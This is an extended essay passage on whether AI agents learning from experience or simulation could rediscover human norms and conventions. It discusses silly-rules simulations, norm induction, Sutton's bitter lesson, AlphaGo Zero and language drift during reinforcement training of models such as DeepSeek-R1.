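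The English deed also shows that a form can outlive its purpose. For centuries a deed needed a seal, which had helped to identify people who could not write their names. By the late twentieth century the seal was often a red paper sticker, and in 1989 Parliament abolished the requirement for individuals. A learner that did not reinvent the seal would have missed nothing useful by then, but it would have needed to know about the requirement to make a valid deed in 1980.

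In whaling, written law spread by borrowing while practice at sea diverged from it. Deal recounts that American whalers had dropped the fast-fish rule, but nineteenth-century American legal scholars didn't notice that their countrymen followed a different custom. They had no reported decisions from their own courts, so they kept relying on British cases and treatises. Evidence from legal texts alone can therefore make borrowing look more important than it is in daily life.

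### From people to other agents

Borrowing and common ancestry create what anthropologists call Galton's problem, after Francis Galton. If ten societies chose independently between two equally good forms of a custom, the chance that all ten would agree is 1 in 512. They would always agree if they had all inherited their form from the same ancestor, but this would reflect only one choice. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that the sample does not remove it completely.

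Shared biology is a more fundamental difficulty in using human history to predict what artificial agents would do. The Inka and the Egyptians never met, but both raised helpless children, feared pain and resented being cheated. Separate societies are therefore repeated experiments with nearly the same kind of learner. In Foerster and colleagues' simulations, changing only the learning rule shifted agents from defection to mostly tit-for-tat. Human societies may similarly have arrived at the same institutions partly because of how people learn, and not only because of the problems they faced.

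The strength of the inference therefore depends on why an institution recurs. Ostrom's communities needed boundaries and monitoring because a shared resource can run out and users can secretly take too much. Any agents in that position would have some reason to develop both, though agents with a perfect record of everyone's use would not need guards. The ancient penalties for violence depend more on human bodies, and the rules about gifts depend on people's tendency to promise things they later regret. An agent without these vulnerabilities might have no use for the same rules, even if many human societies invented them.

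Other animals provide a partial check because they have different brains but face some of the same conflicts. Curry and colleagues note that respect for prior possession is widespread in nature, which is better evidence that it solves a general problem than another human example would be. But animals, like humans, can be injured in fights, and natural selection has shaped their behaviour over many generations. Bloom adds that rats and dogs cooperate but presumably have no notion of what is morally right. If so, similar behaviour can evolve without the rights and duties that some philosophers consider essential to an institution such as property.

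Simulations can vary traits of learners that have stayed almost constant across human history. Researchers could give several kinds of learner the same fishery, changing how they learn, how much they remember and how badly a conflict can hurt them. If most of these populations developed penalties that start small and then increase, the fishery would probably explain why. If only agents with human-like memories and vulnerabilities developed them, the long human record of such penalties would be weak evidence about what other agents need.

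## Do arbitrary rules and etiquette do useful work?

Every society has rules that seem to benefit nobody, such as bans on harmless foods or rules about what to wear to a funeral. Some researchers argue that such rules help the groups that follow them. If so, a group of learners might have reason to adopt them too. The line between the core of human norms, which learners might recover, and the arbitrary details, which they might not, may then be in the wrong place, because these rules look like the clearest examples of arbitrary detail.

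### A pointless taboo

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), using agents that started with no concept of rules or punishment. They published a fuller account in PNAS in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

Eight agents at a time look for berries of 24 colours. A berry is worth 4 points, and there are plenty for everyone. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the value of each berry it eats drops to 1 point. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which colour caused the drop.

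Agents can also zap one another. Normally the agent that zaps loses 20 points and its target loses 35. If a colour is taboo, an agent that eats it becomes marked with a change of colour that only the other agents can see. An agent that zaps a marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20, and the mark then disappears. Punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points if the target is marked and by 55 if it is not.

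One experiment compared populations of agents with no taboo, a taboo on a poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when it was taboo, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effect. Populations with a taboo eventually earned more reward than those without one, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

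The pointless second taboo raised earnings further, but only in the middle of training. The researchers divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with one taboo to 15 with two. Those with two earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The differences in the fourth (p = 0.0005) and fifth (p = 0.003) remained significant after a correction for ten comparisons, but the difference in the sixth did not.

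Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. Enforcing any taboo requires the same skills of noticing a marked agent, chasing it and aiming, while obeying a taboo requires learning to recognise a particular berry. With two taboos, there were more offenders at first, so agents got more practice at punishing. They became quicker and more reliable at it, which made it easier for others to learn what to avoid. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

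To check what individual agents had learned, the researchers put each one in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with two taboos zapped the marked agent sooner and avoided the poisonous berry more. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). The correlation was weaker among populations with two taboos (r = −0.39) and could be due to chance.

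The benefit probably faded because agents that already punish well need no more practice, while the extra taboo still causes needless punishment. This fading may matter less in human societies, which always have children who are still learning. The extra taboo also seemed to make enforcement more stable. In the 2020 paper, some populations with one taboo relapsed into zapping innocent agents, but none with two did.

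The designers chose these taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the taboos did not emerge from the agents' interactions. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that a benefit in the simulation does not establish why human societies have pointless rules.

### Showing that a group enforces its rules

Members of a group can also learn from pointless rules whether the group still punishes offenders. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if breaking it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, even if the people who follow it take it very seriously.

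In their model, a group has 100 members. Some punish every breach they witness, and the rest never do. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim, another is a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. The outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points, but both members still learn something about how common punishers are. Members can leave for a payoff of 0, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the group are punishers.

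Suppose 60% of a group's members are punishers, but an upheaval has left members unsure of this. The simulation gives each member a weak belief, as if it had seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, so its estimate is 1.2/2, or 60%. If a member then meets one non-punisher, its estimate falls to 1.2/3, or 40%, and it may leave a group that was worth staying in. If it instead meets ten bystanders and six are punishers, its estimate stays at 7.2/12, or 60%, and is much more reliable.

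Silly rules provide these extra observations without putting anyone at risk. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules and enforcement took little effort, about 75% of groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. With fewer silly rules, the surviving groups lost most of their members before they stabilised. Silly rules also helped members leave groups when they were better off outside them. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, to their members' benefit.

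However, the rules are useful only if they place a small burden on members. In a group with 60% punishers, a member who is the victim half the time gains 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 points per important interaction on average. Suppose that punishers lose 0.02 points in every interaction by signaling that they will punish. If there are nine silly interactions for each important one, they lose 0.2 points to gain 0.1 and would do better to leave. In simulations with this 0.02-point loss and no upheaval, groups with many silly rules quickly collapsed.

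Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example does not fit this condition well. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. All but one of the men use only dark feathers, and the others mock him for using bright ones. Avoiding bright feathers takes little effort and could show that the group still enforces its rules. Hours of daily work are much harder to justify as a signal, so the arrows may have some other value, or the Awá may simply put up with the burden.

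### What manners express

Etiquette may also be useful as a way to show respect. The philosopher Sarah Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, argues that respecting people requires more than taking their interests into account. She imagines a community in which nobody violates anyone's right to pursue their own goals, or fears that others will. Its members could still stare at their fingernails whenever someone tried to talk to them, as if that person's thoughts and feelings did not matter.

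Buss concludes that respecting people also requires acknowledging their worth directly, and that politeness is the only way to do this. Saying "you are worthy of respect" instead of "please" and "thank you" would just be another way of being polite.

If Buss is right, people need some sign of respect, but it need not be any particular one. She sees few limits on the meaning a group can give to an act. She quotes David Hume's example of a Spanish host, who goes out of the house before his guest to show that he is leaving the guest in charge. In other countries, Hume wrote, the host goes out last as a mark of deference. Either custom works if both people know it, but a guest who knows only one may take offence at the other.

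Some signs of respect are less arbitrary than others. Letting people finish their sentences helps them regardless of local customs, so it could come to signal consideration. Similarly, agents playing the card game Hanabi built conventions on the literal meaning of hints. An isolated population might discover such signs of respect if it had a use for them.

Artificial agents might have no such use for manners. Buss argues that rudeness is harmful partly because it humiliates people and can make them doubt their own worth. She suggests that manners matter less among small children, who have not yet worked out what they and others are worth. Simulated foragers that only collect points have no feelings to hurt. They might benefit from a sign that a stranger intends to cooperate, but they would need some reason to trust it, since, as Buss admits, someone can be polite to a person and then plot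 their murder.

### Are most norms conventional?

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats norms in general as arbitrary. In this theory, a norm is whatever behaviour a community encourages through a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval. Because conventions persist through precedent, the theory implies that almost any behaviour could be appropriate in some culture.

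People can care a great deal about an arbitrary norm. In seventeenth-century Russia, for example, religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than switch from two fingers to three when making the sign of the cross.

"Arbitrary" here means that people could have settled on something else, even something much better or worse. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a norm that requires long conversations about unimportant topics and makes a society less efficient. Learners could discover from their rewards that getting to the point works better. So even if most norms are arbitrary in this sense, as the theory claims, it doesn't follow that learners could only guess at them.

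*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the earlier version and treats even rational calculation as a practice that people learn from their culture. It models people as actors already trained on human language and culture, and the researchers say it explains less about how culture first arose. The theory may explain how a newcomer picks up local norms, but it gives little evidence about what a population without culture could invent. It also concerns norms among strangers, so it does not conflict with the finding that pairs of learners can discover reciprocity.

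### Customs whose purpose nobody knows

Some customs protect people's health even though they look arbitrary to those who follow them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example, in *The Secret of Our Success*, is bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but it can leave enough cyanide to cause serious illness after years of eating the roots. A cook who skipped the other steps would save hours of work and might not notice anything wrong for a long time.

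Köster and colleagues mention a similar custom among some Latin American groups, who add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize. People generally explain this only as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can cause dementia and death.

These customs are a serious problem for the thesis, because an observer could easily mistake them for arbitrary details. A learner that dropped every step without an obvious purpose would sometimes drop one that mattered. The exact procedure may still be partly arbitrary. Many African communities also remove cyanide from manioc by soaking or fermenting it, so a learner could do the same without reproducing the Tukanoan method.

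The poisonous berry is a simple version of the same problem. Agents without a taboo never solved it, mostly because of how they learned. The poisonous colour never changed, so an agent that ate only one colour in each episode could have identified it from experience within 23 episodes. A similar experiment with manioc would take years and make people ill, but a learner that knew some chemistry could test the food for cyanide instead.

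The economist Friedrich Hayek argued, notably in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, that many rules spread because groups that happened to follow them prospered, not because anyone understood what the rules did. Rules can therefore reflect more experience than any individual has, and people who abolish every rule they cannot justify may lose some that they need.

If Hayek is right, a single population may not have enough experience to rediscover these rules. Researchers could instead simulate many populations with different rules and let the successful rules spread. Köster and colleagues suggest adding selection between groups in future work. This would still count as learning without human records, but the simulated world would need to be detailed enough for the rules to matter. For example, selection wouldn't produce manioc processing unless the simulated manioc contained cyanide.

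### Idle and harmful customs

A rule's survival does not prove that it is useful. People who cannot tell which customs protect them have good reason to copy them all, so useless customs survive alongside useful ones. Punishment can also keep a harmful rule in place. Vinitsky and colleagues note that norms can entrench inefficient economies or discriminate against groups. Buss allows that codes of manners may have begun as a way for the powerful to control the weak. Other rules, like the requirement to seal English deeds, outlive their purpose.

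How a custom varies between places can help distinguish important rules from silly ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect important rules to vary only when something causes them to, whereas silly rules can vary for any reason or none. Manioc processing fits this expectation, since people process bitter varieties much more thoroughly than sweet ones. It is harder to see what local conditions would explain the Spanish custom that the host should leave first.

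### Which rule would a learner find?

Suppose that pointless taboos help groups, and that a population of foragers could choose its own. It might discover that adding a pointless taboo to the one on poison improves enforcement. But a ban on almost any of the 23 harmless colours would provide the same practice. A colour that looks like the poison might be a better choice, because banning it would add a margin of safety. Without such a resemblance, the relabelling argument applies, and the population would match another society's choice about once in 23 tries.

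The poisonous berry is different because eating it lowers an agent's later rewards whether or not anyone forbids it. A learner can therefore rediscover a rule from its usefulness only if the alternatives would work less well. Removing cyanide from manioc meets this condition, so it belongs in the functional core even though it looks like an arbitrary detail. A ban on bright feathers probably does not, because a ban on dark feathers could show equally well that the group enforces its rules.

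A learner that joins an existing group can learn such rules from the group's sanctions, just as Köster and colleagues' agents learned to avoid the harmless berry. This can be difficult even for language models, which have learned about social rules from human texts. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in a small community of language models that discussed exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Otherwise they answered "No response."

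Newcomers that could consult only a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model than their usual newcomer. Adding a component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages helped considerably, though some kinds of norm remained hard to learn.

The researchers then gave individual members harmless habits that the community did not enforce. The newcomers copied these too, many of them more often than they followed the real norm. Copying everything is reasonable when it has no downside, so Wynn and colleagues also tested burdensome habits, such as writing a sonnet before each answer, and limited newcomers to 200 words. Preschool children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying is burdensome, but most of the models did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the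 earlier tests, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. The newcomers could have told the habits from the norm, because every established member followed the norm, so a habit that only one of them had could not be it.

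## How far does the bitter lesson reach over social knowledge?

A newcomer could learn that a group wanted "brimble" in place of "because" only if someone in the group revealed it, by example, complaint or instruction. Yet many AI researchers expect systems that learn for themselves to overtake systems that learn from people, often citing Richard Sutton's bitter lesson. Whether the lesson covers social rules depends on which version of it they mean.

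### What Sutton argued

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Then progress slowed, and a rival approach based on search or learning overtook those programs by using far more computation. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. A researcher with a short deadline has to treat computing power as fixed, so expert knowledge looks like the only way to improve. Over a longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those built on expert knowledge.

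In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods. Deep learning, using huge training sets, later did better still.

People have drawn three conclusions from this history. One is that researchers should not write what they know about a subject into their programs. Another is a forecast that the methods that make the best use of growing computation will perform best. Some also forecast that systems trained on their own experience will overtake systems trained on human data.

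The essay supports the advice and the forecast about computation, but it does not contain the forecast about experience. Sutton's best example for this question is speech recognition, because the sounds that make up a word are a matter of convention. The speech recognisers he praises learned thousands of these conventions from recordings of people instead of from rules written by linguists.

A 2026 essay at Econlib, an economics site, shows how easily the two forecasts can be confused. Its evidence that scaling works includes AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself, and GPT-3, which learned from a vast body of human text. Both show the power of computation, but they support opposite conclusions about whether AI needs human data.

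Sutton mentions social life only once in the essay, when he lists "multiple agents" among the things researchers should stop trying to find simple ways to think about. He regards them as part of an arbitrary, endlessly complex world, and wants researchers to build in only methods for capturing that complexity. By this standard, Vinitsky and colleagues should not have given their agents a bonus for punishing in line with the group, since the bonus builds in a theory of how norms work. But such a method still needs contact with the part of the world it is supposed to capture.

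### What AlphaGo Zero found and what it was told

Go is the favourite example of people who think AI can do without human data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly by studying human games (MIT Technology Review, *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own*, 2019). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none (Silver et al., *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). It started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

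During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves that human players had worked out over centuries. Later it came to prefer variations that people seldom played. It could learn this part of a human tradition from its rewards because joseki are mostly good solutions to a problem set by the rules of Go. A player who answers badly in a corner tends to lose points whatever the opponent's customs are.

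The designers supplied the rules of Go, including which moves are legal and how to score the final position. Some of these rules differ between countries. White gets extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second, usually 7.5 in China and 6.5 in Japan. The two countries also count the score differently. A program could use self-play to estimate what komi would make the game fair, but not to learn which country's rules its next opponent would expect.

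Go also has etiquette. Black customarily plays the first move in the upper right corner as a courtesy. The board is symmetrical, so the other three corners are just as good, and by the relabelling argument a self-taught program would choose the upper right about a quarter of the time. Greater skill also didn't make AlphaGo Zero more like human players in general. A similar network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, although it played worse.

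### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data good enough to improve the strongest systems is running out, and that imitation alone is unlikely to take a system far beyond the people it imitates. They predict, as the 2019 essay did not, that new data will have to come from agents' own interactions with the world. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

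Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years, with rewards that depend on what their actions cause. An expert who approves a fitness plan in advance may be wrong, while the user's heart rate will show whether the plan worked. They also accept rewards that people report, such as whether a cake was tasty. They note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes people.

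The agents they have in mind are therefore live learners, unlike the closed population of drivers in the grid town. Sutton made this clearer in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel pointed out that new employees become useful by learning what their clients like and how their company works. Sutton agreed, and took this as a reason not to try to teach an agent everything beforehand. He said the world is so big that nobody could anticipate the particular people an agent will work with.

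In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed apply the same "big world hypothesis" to simulators, which they consider far simpler than the world. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, a closed simulation is a poor place to learn how any actual society works. Sutton would therefore probably accept the claim that isolated learners would miss the details, and he disagrees with its defenders mainly about where agents should get them.

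Sutton also disagrees about how much culture matters. Patel raised Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could reason out how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. That may be right about learning in general, but squirrels have no courts or currencies, so the part Sutton considers small includes most of what people who study institutions want to explain.

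Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. When Patel asked why one could not start with a language model and add experience, Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers become psychologically committed to the human-knowledge approach.

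Sutton's position did not soften in 2026. The journalist Hu Hanyan (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reported a talk Sutton gave in July at the World AI Conference. He told researchers to look for the basic principles of intelligence and leave agents to discover the contents of their particular world, including even three-dimensional space. That week he also announced Oak Lab, a company he founded with Javed to build agents that keep learning from first-hand experience. He admitted that their design cannot be fully built yet and that general AI might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

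### A company without human data

David Silver has made the largest bet on this approach. He left Google DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, and had recruited four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues by September. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is also an investor. So far, the funding and hiring show that informed people take the idea seriously, but not that it works.

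*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes a "superlearner" with no pre-training and no imitation, which would learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They think it could rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology. A learner that rediscovered arithmetic would agree with human mathematicians that seven is prime, but a population that invented a language would be no better at English than before. Nor would it learn human customs unless the builders of its world copied them from human records.

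In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver says that a superintelligence should discover new forms of "science or technology or government or economics for itself". The relabelling argument does not count against this, because a new form of government does not have to match an existing one. A self-taught system might design a better voting rule than any country uses. To advise a country on adopting it, the system would need to know that country's constitution, parties and habits.

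### When people are the subject matter

Silver supports his view with a thought experiment about a language model released in a society that believed the earth was flat. Unless the model could interact with the world, it would keep this error however much it improved its own code. Silver and Sutton similarly argue that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only experiments could have corrected it.

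The argument is convincing about the shape of the earth, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. But a note is money wherever people accept it as money, so a learner that dismissed this belief as superstition would be making a mistake. To learn a convention, the learner needs to know what people believe and do, and human data is direct evidence of that.

The language researcher Anna Rogers (2026) generalises this point in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. She argues that Sutton's warning against building researchers' knowledge into a system leaves a loophole for the knowledge in its training data. Chess and Go made the loophole easy to overlook, because a program can generate as much game data as it needs, choose which positions to study and rely on the quality of the result. But someone has to write a text, and its quality depends on the writer's incentives.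 Model-generated text has the same problem, because the model's knowledge also came from people.

Rogers therefore thinks that scaling up language models has increased their dependence on human knowledge. She considers this dependence unavoidable when human knowledge is a large part of what a system models, rather than just physics or abstract logic. Because the world keeps changing, people will have to keep contributing knowledge, and Rogers argues that they need better incentives to do so.

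*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), compares these models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, though none of them understands the whole economy. Similarly, a language model summarises a huge body of text, with some loss of information, and lets people reorganise it. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

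A model that can address a judge correctly has passed on courtroom etiquette, as a handbook would, rather than rediscovered it. Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are intelligent agents, but this point doesn't depend on that. A system could prove new theorems every day and still need to learn the form of address from people who use it.

Silver likens human data to a fossil fuel, a shortcut that will run out, and self-learning to a renewable fuel. Patel had already answered a similar comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that burning fossil fuels did not leave civilisation at a dead end. Imitation could likewise get a system started, and experience could take it further. The comparison has another flaw when applied to social rules, because people produce new evidence of their customs every day. Old texts do go out of date, however. A model trained on texts up to 2010 would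 predict that Estonians pay in kroons, while an agent buying coffee in Tallinn in 2012 would have learned about the euro when it paid.

### Learning rules by living with people

The coffee buyer illustrates the best reply to Rogers. A society's rules are facts about the world, and an agent that lives there can observe them like any other facts. If learning by observation works well enough, agents will need people but not an archive of human texts.

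Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built a model of such a learner. Its agents gather apples beside a river that gradually becomes polluted, which slows the growth of new apples. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including one that forbids taking apples from another agent's territory and one that requires cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted. A fourth agent arrives without knowing any of the norms and watches the others.

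The newcomer assumes that the others want apples and may also share some norms. If an agent keeps walking past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, its behaviour makes little sense unless something forbids it to take them. The newcomer updates its belief in each possible norm by Bayes' rule, which in simplified form is

new odds = old odds × P(what the agent did | norm) / P(what the agent did | no norm)

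Suppose the newcomer starts out 5% confident that the territory norm exists, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that, on each occasion, an agent is twice as likely to leave a neighbour's apples alone if the norm exists. After the newcomer sees this happen eight times, the odds are 256 to 19, or about 93% confidence. After a ninth time, confidence is above 96%.

In the experiment, no agent punished anyone, but the newcomer still learned most of the five norms within 300 steps through observation. Oldenburg and Tan compare this with the millions of steps learners need when they work out norms from rewards and sanctions alone.

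The designers gave the newcomer a great deal of help, though. It could see everything the others did, already understood how the apples and the river worked, and was designed to try to comply with any norm it discovered. It also had a list of 68 possible norms that included the five real ones, and picking five from 68 takes only about 23 bits of information. Nobody could write a comparable list for a whole society. The model's speed depends on a hand-built theory of multiple agents, which is just the kind of theory that Sutton's essay argues researchers should avoid.

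### Errors, rare rules and other people's patience

The newcomer also learned many norms that did not exist. Oldenburg and Tan counted a norm as learned when the newcomer's belief in it reached 95%.

| Share of the 300 steps completed | Real norms that the newcomer had learned | Share of its learned norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

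By the end, the newcomer had learned about two false norms for every real one. Some were harmless near-duplicates, such as a duty to clean the river at 40% pollution as well as at 30%. Others came from coincidences. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. Language models made a similar mistake in Wynn and colleagues' experiment by copying individual members' habits along with the group's norm.

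An agent that believes in many false norms would mostly waste its own time avoiding things that nobody minds. Missing a real norm is more likely to harm others. The newcomer had trouble learning that the farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, and its belief in that duty averaged only 40% after 300 steps. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the newcomer could not tell a duty that is hard to fulfil from one that doesn't exist.

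Rules that seldom apply are harder still to learn. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan replaced each agent with an inexperienced one when its lifespan ended. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties specific to one role did not reliably survive with lifespans of 600 steps, and the population eventually forgot all of them. Each role had only two agents, so a new cleaner had one other cleaner to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, and they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through, which left even less to observe.

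Much of the law concerns rare events. If a rule comes up once in a thousand interactions on average, an agent has a 37% chance of not meeting it in its first thousand, and needs about 3,000 to be 95% sure of meeting it once. One encounter may be too few to identify the rule, and may come too late, as when an agent learns of a limitation period by missing it. Similarly, Farrell and colleagues note that language models tend to be least accurate about what is rare in their training data. A statute can state a rare rule exactly, so an agent that reads it doesn't have to wait for an example, but that agent is no longer learning from scratch, however much else it learns from experience.

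Learning from sanctions also burdens other people, who have to suffer an offence before they can object to it. Rogers asks readers to imagine a company that trained its customer service chatbot on live customers, who would have to deal with its errors. Observation reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some rules become visible only when someone breaks them.

This burden weakens the bitter lesson on its own terms. Sutton's argument depends on the falling price of computation, which lets a general but inefficient method overtake an efficient one built on human knowledge. A simulated driver can crash a million times for very little money. But people's patience does not grow as computation gets cheaper, so a method that can learn a custom from nine observations keeps its advantage over one that needs a million offences.

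Agents would offend people far less often if they shared what they learned. Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world anew, whereas a digital system could learn once and be copied. If learning a community's customs takes 1,000 offences, 10,000 agents learning separately will commit ten million, but a single agent could commit the first 1,000 and pass on the results. Those results would be a record of how people behaved and what they objected to, so later agents would again be learning from human data, even though a machine had collected it.

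### Replacing hand-written rules with data

Of the three conclusions people draw from the bitter lesson, the advice against hand-coding holds up best, because social rules are too numerous, local and changeable for designers to write down. Human data often makes it possible to follow this advice. Designers who exclude such data still want their agents to behave acceptably, so they tend to write the missing knowledge into the rewards. In the driving experiments, for example, Chang and colleagues used no demonstrations but wrote a crosswalk rule into the rewards, while Cornelisse and colleagues used half an hour of recordings and a much simpler reward.

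Similar trade-offs occur with language models. Rogers mentions OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever's view that the reinforcement learning now added after pre-training takes more knowledge engineering than pre-training does. Researchers who cut out human data to follow the bitter lesson may therefore end up doing more of the knowledge engineering that Sutton warned against.

Silver and Sutton propose a way to avoid some of this. A neural network would turn signals from the environment into a reward, and users' feedback would gradually adjust the network. Someone who wants to get fitter might start with a reward based on steps and sleep, then report feeling exhausted, and the reward would change. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of independent learning, much as the recorded driving guided self-play.

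Feedback from users is less suitable for learning norms, because many norms protect people other than the user. A user whose agent jumps a queue may be pleased with the result. The people it pushed past are the ones who could tell it that it broke a rule, so the reward would have to include their objections too.

The forecast about computation needs a condition because more computation can't supply a fact that has left no trace in the data, such as when a village shop closes for lunch. More computation can still help a learner find good strategies, as it did in Go, and extract more from the data it has. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and might not apply to the next 70.

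The forecast about experience could be right that agents' own data will eventually dwarf human texts. AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human one it started with, and a proof checker could test them all without consulting anyone. But an agent can test a guess about table manners only by interacting with people.

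## What follows for AI systems trained more by experience than by imitation?

Most language models now learn in two stages. They first learn to imitate large amounts of human text, and then learn to complete tasks through reinforcement learning. If Silver and Sutton are right about experience, the second stage will become much larger than the first. Such systems start with human conventions and so don't have to rediscover them, but they may lose them as training continues.

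### Losing an inherited language

*DeepSeek-R1*, a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), reports an early example. The model R1-Zero began as a text predictor trained mainly on English and Chinese. The developers then trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, rewarding only correct answers and a required format. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But it also began to mix English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

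For each problem, the training method sampled 16 outputs and made the better ones more likely. This reinforced everything in a successful output, including the wording. If a correct solution switched into Chinese halfway through, the switch became more likely too, even if it had not helped solve the problem. The reward did not discourage switching, because it was the same for a correct answer in any mixture of languages.

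For the successor, R1, the developers started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. If 180 of 200 words were in English, the reward was 0.9. In a test on a smaller model, consistency gradually worsened without this reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. Keeping this convention therefore had little effect on performance, but the developers first had to notice the problem and find a way to measure it, and counting words would probably not work for a convention such as tact.

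By 2026, users of AI coding agents had begun using the name "Claudish" for the compressed English that Anthropic's Claude and other agents tend to write. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng says expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on" pack complicated relationships into a few words. Deng built a translator for Claudish. In one example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge." Deng does not say that reinforcement learning caused this style, and technical texts or users' ratings could also have contributed.

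Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, test the cause more directly. They measure drift as the average of D(h ‖ π), where h describes the reasoning and answers people would produce and π describes the model's. They prove that training on a fixed set of examples puts an upper limit on drift, while rewarding only correct answers does not.

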